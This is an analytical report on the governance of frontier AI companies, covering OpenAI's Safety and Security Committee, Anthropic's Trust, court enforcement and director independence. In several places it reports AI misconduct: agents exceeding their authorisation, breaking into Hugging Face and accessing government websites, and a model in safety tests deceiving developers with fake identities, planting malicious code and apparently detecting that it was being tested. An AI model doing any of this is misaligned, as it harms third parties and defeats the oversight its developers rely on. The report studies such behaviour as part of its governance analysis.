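Most of these powers depend on the phrase "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. OpenAI also has not published the contract or the written consent of September 2024. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, concludes that the public does not know what approval rights the committee has in practice. California's Attorney General should know more, because OpenAI must send that office the contract and any important amendment to it.

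Paragraph 8 of the agreement partly defines safety and security issues. As Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out, they include "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role. This suggests that the committee can bring a question under the mission-only rule by acting on it. But it can act only within its authority, and the limits of that authority are in the unpublished consent.

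Suppose Heron is a friendly chatbot that passes every test for weapons and cyberattacks, but some lonely users talk to it all night and become seriously ill. The company's Preparedness Framework would probably not stop the launch. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger under the framework only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Harm that builds up over months of conversation fits this criterion poorly. Managers might say that the chatbot's personality is a matter of product design and outside the committee's authority.

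The committee would have a good answer, because Kolter told O'Brien that its work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including effects on mental health. By then, the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT were suing OpenAI for wrongful death. Paragraph 12 of the agreement deals with risks to teenagers separately and does not mention the committee, but this would give managers only a weak reply, since OpenAI can have both a general duty to protect teenagers and a committee that checks whether it does so. A bigger difficulty is that such harm mostly appears after launch, when the committee would have to change or withdraw a product that millions of people use. The term "mitigation measures" is probably broad enough to allow this, but the agreement's only example is halting a release.

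A military contract is harder to classify. OpenAI has one with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed it. Imagine that a defence ministry wants to buy access to Heron after its public launch:

- If officers will use the ordinary version to draft memos, the company is releasing nothing new and the contract looks like any other sale.
- If the ministry wants a version that no longer refuses to help plan attacks, the company must remove safeguards and deploy the result, which is very close to releasing a new model.
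- If the ministry will use the ordinary version to choose targets, the model is the same but the stakes are much higher. Some people would call this a safety issue and others a question of foreign policy.

If the contract counts as a safety issue, the committee has a say and the company's directors must ignore the revenue. Otherwise, the directors may weigh the revenue as usual, without the committee's involvement. The managers who negotiate the contract will usually be the first to classify it, and they have a reason to call it an ordinary sale.

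### Two formal delays and many informal ones

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release.

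Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that an outside body at either company has changed when a model came out. Anthropic's trust has no comparable record. Kolter was under oath, and Musk's lawyers had strong reason to challenge him. But he is a director of the nonprofit, and showing that the committee was independent and active helped OpenAI's defence.

The informal delays may reveal more than the formal ones. If a request for data held up a model, managers were presumably waiting for the committee's review before launching it. This is how an approval right would work, whatever the contract calls it. It could also be just a habit, which managers might abandon when a competitor is about to launch.

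Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. His words could describe a three-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait to repair a dangerous fault. It is also unclear whether either formal delay came after October 2025. If both came earlier, the committee was acting for a board that still controlled the entire company, and the new contract remains untested.

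Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has asked only for things they were willing to give. Two formal requests in the 20 months after Altman left the committee are not obviously too few, because staff who expect hard questions from Kolter may fix problems before he sees them. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with paragraph 11 based on this testimony. That seems right, because the committee clearly can delay a model. It is unclear whether the committee could stop a model that Altman badly wanted to launch, and nothing in the testimony suggests that it has tried.

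### The committee and the company's own rules

The committee's review comes on top of the company's own procedure, in which staff test a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and executives decide. The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" ability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create unprecedented ways. OpenAI treats some other dangers, such as a model that deliberately does badly on tests or undermines its own safeguards, only as research topics and has not set High and Critical thresholds for them.

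In May 2026 the company added the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The table compares the two documents with the committee's powers, and largely follows Not For Private Gain's interpretation of the documents.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Safety and Security Committee |
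|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Company managers | Directors of the nonprofit |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered | Oversight of development, but no clear power to forbid use |
| A model that reaches Critical | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No rule that development must stop | Can require safeguards or halt the release |
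| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Could presumably demand it |
| What backs it | The company's own promise | Penalties under SB 53 | A contract and agreements with two attorneys general |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" and doubts that OpenAI is still committed to promises that appear only in the older one. That doubt may be excessive, because the Preparedness Framework remains in force and a company will naturally promise little in a document it can be fined for breaking. But the comparison shows which promises OpenAI could break without a penalty under SB 53, including the promise to halt development of a Critical model.

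OpenAI committed to reviewing the older framework at least once a year but has not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also has no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Without these safeguards, managers have to decide in each case how much protection is enough. The committee can disagree with their decisions, but it has no written standard to cite.

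### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

This gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for its next model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a Critical model can discover unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities before deployment.

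Later that month the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. At the start of September it rated Astra Critical and launched it as GPT-6 Astra, without having published the new framework.

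OpenAI can still launch a model rated Critical if the safeguards are adequate. It had isolated its test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and added monitoring. It also limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures instead of drawing them from an existing standard. OpenAI could reply that nobody can write good safeguards for abilities they have not yet seen. That would justify writing the standard late, but it is a weaker excuse for launching before finishing a standard that OpenAI was already working on.

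There is no public record of who made the final decision, and OpenAI does not appear to have described the committee's role in the launch. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article relaying a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If so, the committee must have approved the launch, but the article does not report a vote. If the committee can only object, it may have studied Astra for weeks or barely looked at it. By 11 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

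Christiano joined the committee about a week later. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also argued that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". People outside OpenAI cannot verify the committee's behaviour, so they cannot judge its handling of Astra by this standard.

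On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that it created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The tests were simulations, and the model often seemed to detect this, so it might behave differently in the real world. It is unclear whether the committee saw these or similar results before the launch. If it did not, it judged Astra without important evidence. Otherwise, it either found the safeguards sufficient or had some other reason for not objecting.

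### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. The model was better than earlier ones at continuing when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and keeping to what the user had allowed.

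None of the coverage mentions the committee. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jackson calls the company's decision "seemingly unilateral". The simplest explanation is that researchers found the problem and managers cancelled the release, so the committee had nothing to halt.

Managers probably made this decision themselves, though the committee may have been involved. The public learned about the committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify, so a third could easily have gone unreported. Or the committee might have asked for the data that exposed the fault, or told managers privately that the model would not pass. But OpenAI had good reason to give the committee any credit it deserved, because a halt by the committee would have shown two attorneys general that the new structure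 worked.

The cancellation also came in unusual circumstances. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. Altman had joined the calls for a slowdown, and leaders of AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. Launching a model that tended to exceed its instructions would have been awkward that week, even for a company that cared only about profit. OpenAI had also just released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It therefore gave up much less than it would have by withholding its only new model.

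The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra does not seem to come from the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, because a tendency to exceed instructions is not one of the three abilities the framework tracks. Managers appear to have applied a stricter test than their written rules required. They deserve credit, but they could drop an unwritten test as easily as they adopted it. The committee could prevent that, since paragraph 11 lets it insist on a stricter standard than the company's own. It may soon have reason to do so, because OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and someone will have to judge whether the next version has lost the fault or only become better at hiding it.

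OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a general account of how the company contains models during research, monitors them during internal use and protects against misuse after release. But by December 2026, three months after launching its first Critical model, OpenAI had apparently not published a revised Preparedness Framework or the safeguards such a model must have.

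## How these powers can be amended, dissolved or enforced in court

A company that dislikes a decision by its outside body can try to take away the body's power, or ignore the decision and see whether anyone sues. Anthropic's Trust could lose its power fairly easily, because the company's seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and win a shareholder vote. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be harder to abolish, but its power over releases depends on an unpublished contract that few people could ask a court to enforce.

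### The original failsafe at Anthropic

From the start, Anthropic included what it called a "failsafe", which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The company did not say how large the supermajority had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether a few friendly investors had enough votes to remove the Trust. This was one reason for the suggestion on LessWrong that the Trust might be powerless.

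In 2024 a blog that tracks the safety practices of AI companies obtained the company's 2023 charter from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds, which rose in November 2025. Stockholders could reach them in either of two ways:

| Type of vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock (sold to early investors), and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
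| One vote by all voting stock except the Trust's | 75% | 85% |

At least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five, also had to approve any change to the charter's provisions on the Trust. Once the Trust had chosen three of the five, weakening it would have required votes from at least two of the directors it chose. AI Lab Watch thought this would protect the Trust well. But the Trust filled its seats slowly, and the protection was much weaker while it had only one director on the board.

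The charter left unclear how the failsafe would work. Delaware law gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would worsen the rights of that class. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so the trustees could presumably have blocked an amendment that removed the share's voting rights. Stockholders would then have had to change the Trust itself, for instance by altering the rules for choosing trustees, which are in the unpublished trust agreement. AI Lab Watch concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from that agreement, so the thresholds addressed only part of the criticism.

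### Seven founders and a shareholder vote

Since the stock market listing, dissolving the Trust has required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, NPR reports. In one respect this protects the Trust better than the old three-group vote did, because any one founder can now block dissolution. The founders own almost equal amounts of stock, so six of them could have supplied the 75% required under the old rule.

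How much the shareholder vote adds depends on whether Founder LLC's 50.1% counts in it, and press accounts of the prospectus do not settle this. The Class F share votes on most matters that come before stockholders, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes a warning to buyers of Class A shares that they cannot swing a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". This suggests that the 50.1% counts. But if it does, the shareholder vote adds nothing, because seven founders who agree can always cast the Class F vote. Lawyers do not usually add a condition that is certain to be met, unless they are restating a vote that the law requires.

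If the 50.1% counts, the seven founders can dissolve the Trust even if every other shareholder objects, provided all seven agree.

If only Class A shares count, the founders need help. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), which is not a strong source, puts the total after the listing at about 13.2 billion shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Google's parent company owns 1.79 billion non-voting shares, or 32% of all such shares, which implies a total of about 5.6 billion. That leaves roughly 7.6 billion Class A shares:

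- A majority is about 3.8 billion votes.
- The founders have about 1.68 billion after their sales in the listing, based on the holdings that Financial Express took from the prospectus. This is 22% of the Class A vote and includes some stock options.
- They need another 2.1 billion votes, or about 36% of the Class A shares that other people own.

The founders would therefore have to win over large investors, though far fewer than a majority. Investors might not need much persuading if the trustees were delaying a profitable model.

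Employees could also help the founders. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita objected to the new rule because founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralize the Trust's rights in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests. His comment makes most sense if the employees' Class E shares can vote in such a fight. Without those votes, employees may have less influence than their wealth suggests. Their estimated $232 billion in equity equals about 2.8 billion shares at the offer price, almost exactly the number of employee options and unvested stock units that Freedom Bunker lists. Options and unvested units normally carry no vote until they turn into shares.

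Dissolving the Trust would probably take too long to save a single launch. Suppose the directors order a halt to Heron on day 32 and all seven founders decide the same day to dissolve the Trust. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholder meeting, so the vote could not take place before day 42, and listed companies usually need longer to prepare the documents. The directors who ordered the halt would presumably still be in office after the vote. But the founders could benefit from their power to dissolve the Trust without using it, because trustees who know about it may avoid a confrontation over Heron to keep their influence over later models.

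It is also unclear how the rule works when founders leave. If the Trust's terms literally require the consent of all seven, a single death could make the Trust impossible to dissolve. If they require only the consent of the remaining founders, three people could end up making the decision. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, and the Class F and Class E shares disappear when the transition ends.

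Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. According to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone not bound by the mission obtained the share. Such plans are meant, according to the filing, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That obligation would protect the mission much less than the Trust does, because nobody with a duty to the mission would choose the directors.

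### Whether there should be a way out

There is a good case for letting somebody overrule the trustees, because trustees who answer to nobody could harm both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic's failsafe may explain why the company has so far avoided the kind of crisis OpenAI had in 2023. That is hard to test, because the trustees have never publicly opposed the company. Fried and Reiter also accept that a failsafe makes trustees more likely to do too little.

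However, they argue for a failsafe controlled by investors, and they wrote before Anthropic published the new rule. The 2026 version gives the decision first to the founders, who run the company and whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. If the 50.1% counts, the rule protects investors from bad trustees only if the founders also want the trustees gone. It protects the founders, who need protection least because they already elect three directors and influence the choice of a fourth.

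The founders could keep their power to dissolve the Trust but have any decision to use it take effect only after a delay, such as a year. They could still remove reckless trustees eventually, but they could not use the rule to release Heron on time. There is a case for leaving this power with the founders, who may well be the best people to judge whether trustees are still serving the Trust's purpose, and who created the Trust when they could have kept all the power for themselves. However, a company in real danger from its trustees might not be able to wait a year.

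### Changing the rules at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group through its Class N shares. The company cannot change the rights of these shares without the Foundation's consent, and investors cannot outvote it on this, however much stock they buy. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice of major changes. By comparison, Anthropic's 2023 charter gave the Trust five calendar days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock carrying a majority of the votes.

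The attorneys general have a right to be told of a change but not to veto it, so it would go ahead if they did nothing. Within 21 days they could ask questions, negotiate or prepare a lawsuit, and the threat of a public dispute with two states might be enough to stop the change.

Notice matters here because the Foundation might agree to weaken its own powers. Most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so if OpenAI Group asked for a change to the Class N shares or to the SSC's contract, largely the same people would be on both sides of the negotiation. One founder can save Anthropic's Trust by refusing consent, but the equivalent protection at OpenAI would have to come from Foundation directors who are not on OpenAI Group's board, such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, and they might not have enough votes.

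A stock market listing would not by itself remove these powers. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares after a sale of shares to the public, just as Anthropic's Trust still has its Class T share. The contract with the SSC would also continue, unless it has a clause ending it when the company lists.

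Preparing for a stock market listing endangers these powers more than the listing itself, because companies usually rewrite their charters beforehand, which gives everyone a chance to renegotiate earlier agreements. After that process, Anthropic's trustees could apparently choose only three directors freely, instead of four. OpenAI would have to get any such change past the Foundation and the two attorneys general.

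A stock market listing could help outsiders judge the committee's power, because American securities rules require a company to publish its most important contracts when it registers to sell shares. An agreement that lets the controlling shareholder's committee halt the main product would probably qualify, so the public might learn whether releases need the SSC's approval or the SSC can only object to them.

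### Who can go to court

Suppose OpenAI's managers launch Heron although the SSC has ordered a halt. The Foundation could sue OpenAI Group for breaking the contract or replace the company's directors. If it did neither, the attorneys general of both states could act, because they enforce the terms of the restructuring and oversee the charity on behalf of the public. They would not need to own shares or show that the launch had harmed them, but they would need to know about it, and they have many other duties. Both are also elected and may not want to sue a large employer over a popular product.

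No public official has a similar role at Anthropic. The company and its large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust's terms, but Anthropic had not published how much stock stockholders must have held, or for how long. AI Lab Watch worried that this enforcement power could be a simple way to undermine the Trust. The company's managers could, for example, sue trustees for giving investors' interests too little weight.

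Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue the directors over how they balance profit against the public benefit, if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold enormously:

| | Shares needed to sue | Value at the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of about 13.2 billion shares | about 264 million | about $22 billion |
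| Listed-company minimum | 24,097 | $2 million |

Before the listing, only a very large investor or a group of them could bring such a case. Now a charity worried about AI or a hedge fund that thinks Anthropic is too cautious could buy enough stock to sue. At OpenAI, which has not listed, stockholders must still own the full 2%.

A stockholder's suit to delay a model's release would be easier to start than to win, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The stockholder would have to show more than that the launch was risky. The case would be strongest if managers had hidden test results from the board, because the directors' decision would then be less clearly informed, but the stockholder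 would first have to find out about those results.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the largest attempt so far by a private person to hold an AI company to its mission. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its main early donors, sued in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Sam Altman and others had breached it by building a business on the nonprofit's work, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves.

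In March 2025 the judge in Musk's lawsuit refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, on the terms it had agreed with the two attorneys general. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), about 21 months after he sued.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is weak evidence of what an attorney general could achieve. Musk had to rely on his own dealings with OpenAI, and his motives were easy to question because he owned a competing AI company. An attorney general represents the public and would not have to prove an agreement about past donations. Neither California nor Delaware was a party to the case, so the verdict does not prevent either state from suing.

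The case shows how slow this kind of enforcement is. Musk could pay for the best lawyers, yet the restructuring he opposed was complete seven months before the jury decided. Someone who wanted to stop Heron would have to persuade a judge to act within days, before a full trial.

Musk's suit was more useful as a source of information. Much of what the public knows about the directors' distrust of Altman, and about the SSC's two formal delays, comes from testimony in the case. A failed lawsuit can therefore still help people judge an outside body, but the public can't count on a wealthy, aggrieved co-founder to bring one.

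### Whether a contract can bind a board

The SSC's power over OpenAI Group depends on whether a company can promise by contract to get another party's consent before it acts. Delaware law was unclear about this until recently because it gives the board authority to run the company, and a court may find that directors had no right to give up too much of that authority.

Before it listed in 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision that covered most of what a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the approval rights were invalid because they left the board with too little power. The judge noted that the company could have achieved much the same thing through its charter, where every buyer of shares could see it.

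Many companies had similar agreements with founders or large investors, and within months the state legislature added Section 122(18) to Delaware's corporation law. The section, in force since August 2024, lets a company make such contracts with its current or future stockholders. A contract may bar the company from certain actions or require it to get approval from named people or bodies first, but it may not include anything that would be unlawful in the company's charter. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late, so the older question of how much power a board could give up by contract without the statute remains open.

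OpenAI's contract appears to fit the new rule well. The Foundation is a stockholder of OpenAI Group, the SSC is a body that the contract can name, and Delaware law lets a charter transfer powers away from the board. A court should therefore treat a properly written right to approve releases as binding, and the directors could not avoid it merely by arguing that release decisions fall under their authority. Anthropic could give its trustees the same right by contract, since the Trust is also a stockholder.

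Even with a binding contract, the Foundation would need a useful remedy from the court. Courts usually make a party that breaks a contract pay for the loss, but the Foundation owns part of OpenAI Group and would probably gain money if Heron sold well, so it would have no financial loss to claim. The only useful remedy is an order that stops the launch or withdraws the model. The Foundation would have to get it quickly, because the order would come too late if OpenAI had already published the model's weights.

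The directors still owe their ordinary duties when they carry out such a contract, because section 122(18) does not change those duties. In most companies, the contract could conflict with the stockholders' interests. OpenAI's mission-only rule makes such a conflict less likely on questions of safety and security.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's made such a contract when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. The two companies agreed to keep a separate board at Ben & Jerry's. According to Fried and Reiter, nine of the eleven directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and only they could remove one another. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed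 the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

For about twenty years the board and Unilever settled their conflicts in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory on which the local economy depended. The board had no clear right to decide which factories stayed open, so this suggests that a contract can give an outside body influence beyond its exact terms, as long as the owner wants to avoid conflict.

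The board and Unilever came into conflict in July 2021, when the board decided that the brand should not be sold in Israeli-occupied territory and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Without the board's agreement, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board's contract covered what the brand stood for, but the board could only complain to the press, because the staff who ran the website answered to the chief executive.

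In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner and transferred the local business to him, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. This let him keep selling the ice cream indefinitely in the places where the board had wanted sales to stop. The board sued on 5 July, after the deal had closed. Its agreement with Unilever said that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to a court order. On 22 August a federal judge still refused to block the deal, because the board had not shown that it would suffer such damage. The ruling came 48 days after the board sued, which is six days longer than Heron takes to go from training to launch.

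Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent board settled in December 2022, but the settlement led to new disputes. Unilever promised $5 million over two years to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select, though it could refuse a group on reasonable grounds. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking the board's public statements and threatening to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims, and the case was still pending in May 2026.

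Fried and Reiter treat all this as a failure of the guardians, who hurt Unilever's investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. It is hard to dispute that the outcome was the opposite of what the guardians wanted, but less certain that they hurt investors. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company published disappointing results in the same days, and a press report from that week blamed rising commodity costs. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

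They also argue that the board went beyond its mission, which the company's articles called "nonpartisan" and which had focused on the environment, farming and fair trade. But the same articles spoke of eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", and the directors could reasonably think their decision fell under that aim. OpenAI and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have the same argument over whether a military contract is a matter of "safety and security". If they do, managers can sign the contract first, and the committee would then have to sue.

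Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. That month Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits for directors, which forced Mittal off the board, and most of her colleagues left around the same time. Under the original articles, only the independent directors could remove one another, but the term limits removed Mittal without a vote. The 25-year-old contract did not prevent these departures.

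The OpenAI Foundation is in a much stronger position than Ben & Jerry's board was. Ben & Jerry's directors had no power over Unilever, which owned all the shares and chose the chief executive, and no public official was responsible for defending their mission. The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors if they ignore the SSC, and two attorneys general can ask the Foundation to explain itself if it does not.

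But OpenAI's managers could still try what Unilever did in Israel, by licensing Heron to a partner that would then release it. The SSC would have to show that its contract covers the licence as well as the launch, preferably before the partner gets the model.

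## How independent the members are of the company's money

If OpenAI Group ignored an order from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the OpenAI Foundation could replace the company's directors. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on their own seats.

A person can be independent of a company in three ways, and may have one kind of independence without the others:

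- *Financial independence* means that he gains nothing personally when the company does well.
- *Independent appointment* means that the people he oversees did not choose him and cannot remove him.
- *Undivided loyalty* means that he owes no duty to anyone whose interests may conflict with his task.

Independence from the company's money is separate from independence from its chief executive. For example, a retired judge whom the chief executive picked may own no stock, while an investor who bought shares on the open market owes the chief executive nothing but still wants the shares to rise.

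### Nine directors on two boards

The table lists the Foundation's directors since Paul Christiano's appointment, with the business ties that Not For Private Gain and OpenAI Report Card have collected.

| Director | On OpenAI Group's board? | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; has stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with it |
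| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer; owns part of Cerebras, a supplier |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs the digital bank Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the financial company BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
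| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No | None listed |

A *dual director*, who sits on both boards, has two sets of duties. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. As directors of OpenAI Group, dual directors normally balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. The mission-only rule removes most of this conflict on safety and security issues. The conflict remains when directors must decide whether something is a safety issue, or when the Foundation judges the company board's actions.

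Suppose the SSC halts Heron, but OpenAI Group's directors let the managers launch it anyway. If a simple majority of the Foundation's board is enough to replace those directors, it would take six of eleven votes. Only Kolter and Christiano had no vote on the launch, so at least four dual directors would have to act against a decision that they or their colleagues had just made. A director who voted for the launch because he thought it was safe will probably still think so when he votes as a director of the Foundation.

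Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to choose the company's directors means very little if the dual directors are loyal mainly to the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays is some evidence against this, although it concerns the committee, not the full board.

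Taylor's testimony at the same trial supports the critics. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have been thinking of oversight. But he chairs both boards, and he did not mention safety oversight, the nonprofit's most important power over the company.

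In *Our structure*, OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because a separate board can easily be uninformed, as OpenAI's directors were when they learned of ChatGPT's launch after the fact. Directors who sit on both boards at least attend the meetings where the company makes its plans.

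But Kolter and Christiano also attend those meetings, as observers without a vote. They can hear what the company's directors hear without owing a duty to its stockholders. OpenAI's argument is therefore a good reason to have the Foundation's directors sit in on the company's meetings, but a weaker reason to make them directors of the company.

The agreement with California also requires dual directors to take annual training on their two sets of duties. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The training can help by reminding directors which duty applies to a vote, but they will still know how the vote affects the company they help run.

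The overlap may also affect how the Foundation spends its money. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their for-profit businesses, so Not For Private Gain asks why OpenAI's share came from the Foundation. The grant may well do good, but a board with no ties to the company would have had more reason to ask the company to pay.

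### Directors whose companies deal with OpenAI

Six of the nine directors of OpenAI Group have a business tie to OpenAI or its market. The agreement with California requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets this standard.

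The result depends almost entirely on how strictly one reads the standard. If only employees and managers fail it, eight of the nine directors pass. If directors with business ties also fail, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman pass, two short of a majority. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* raised the same doubt at the time of the restructuring, when four of the eight directors plausibly fell short. OpenAI has since added two more directors with business ties.

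The OpenAI Foundation said in July 2026 that Vélez and Vince had led large institutions through technological change. Taylor said their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses. Vince was once the chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, which is useful experience for a board that has to consider unlikely disasters. Both of their companies are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website.

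Some of these ties are more serious than others. BNY is a financial company that buys software from many suppliers, so it will matter little to Vince whether Heron arrives in March or May. Taylor's company, Sierra, has products that depend on OpenAI's models, so it could gain a good deal from a better one. But a customer may also favor caution, because it would not want an unsafe model answering its own clients.

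Suppliers benefit when OpenAI sells more, because it then needs more computing power and electricity. About two months after the restructuring agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo own equity. It has also been in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, where Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion. According to OpenAI Report Card, a House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings.

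None of this shows how a director will vote. For example, D'Angelo was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Still, when a director supports Heron's launch, an outsider cannot tell whether he is thinking about the public or his own company, and the director may not be entirely sure either.

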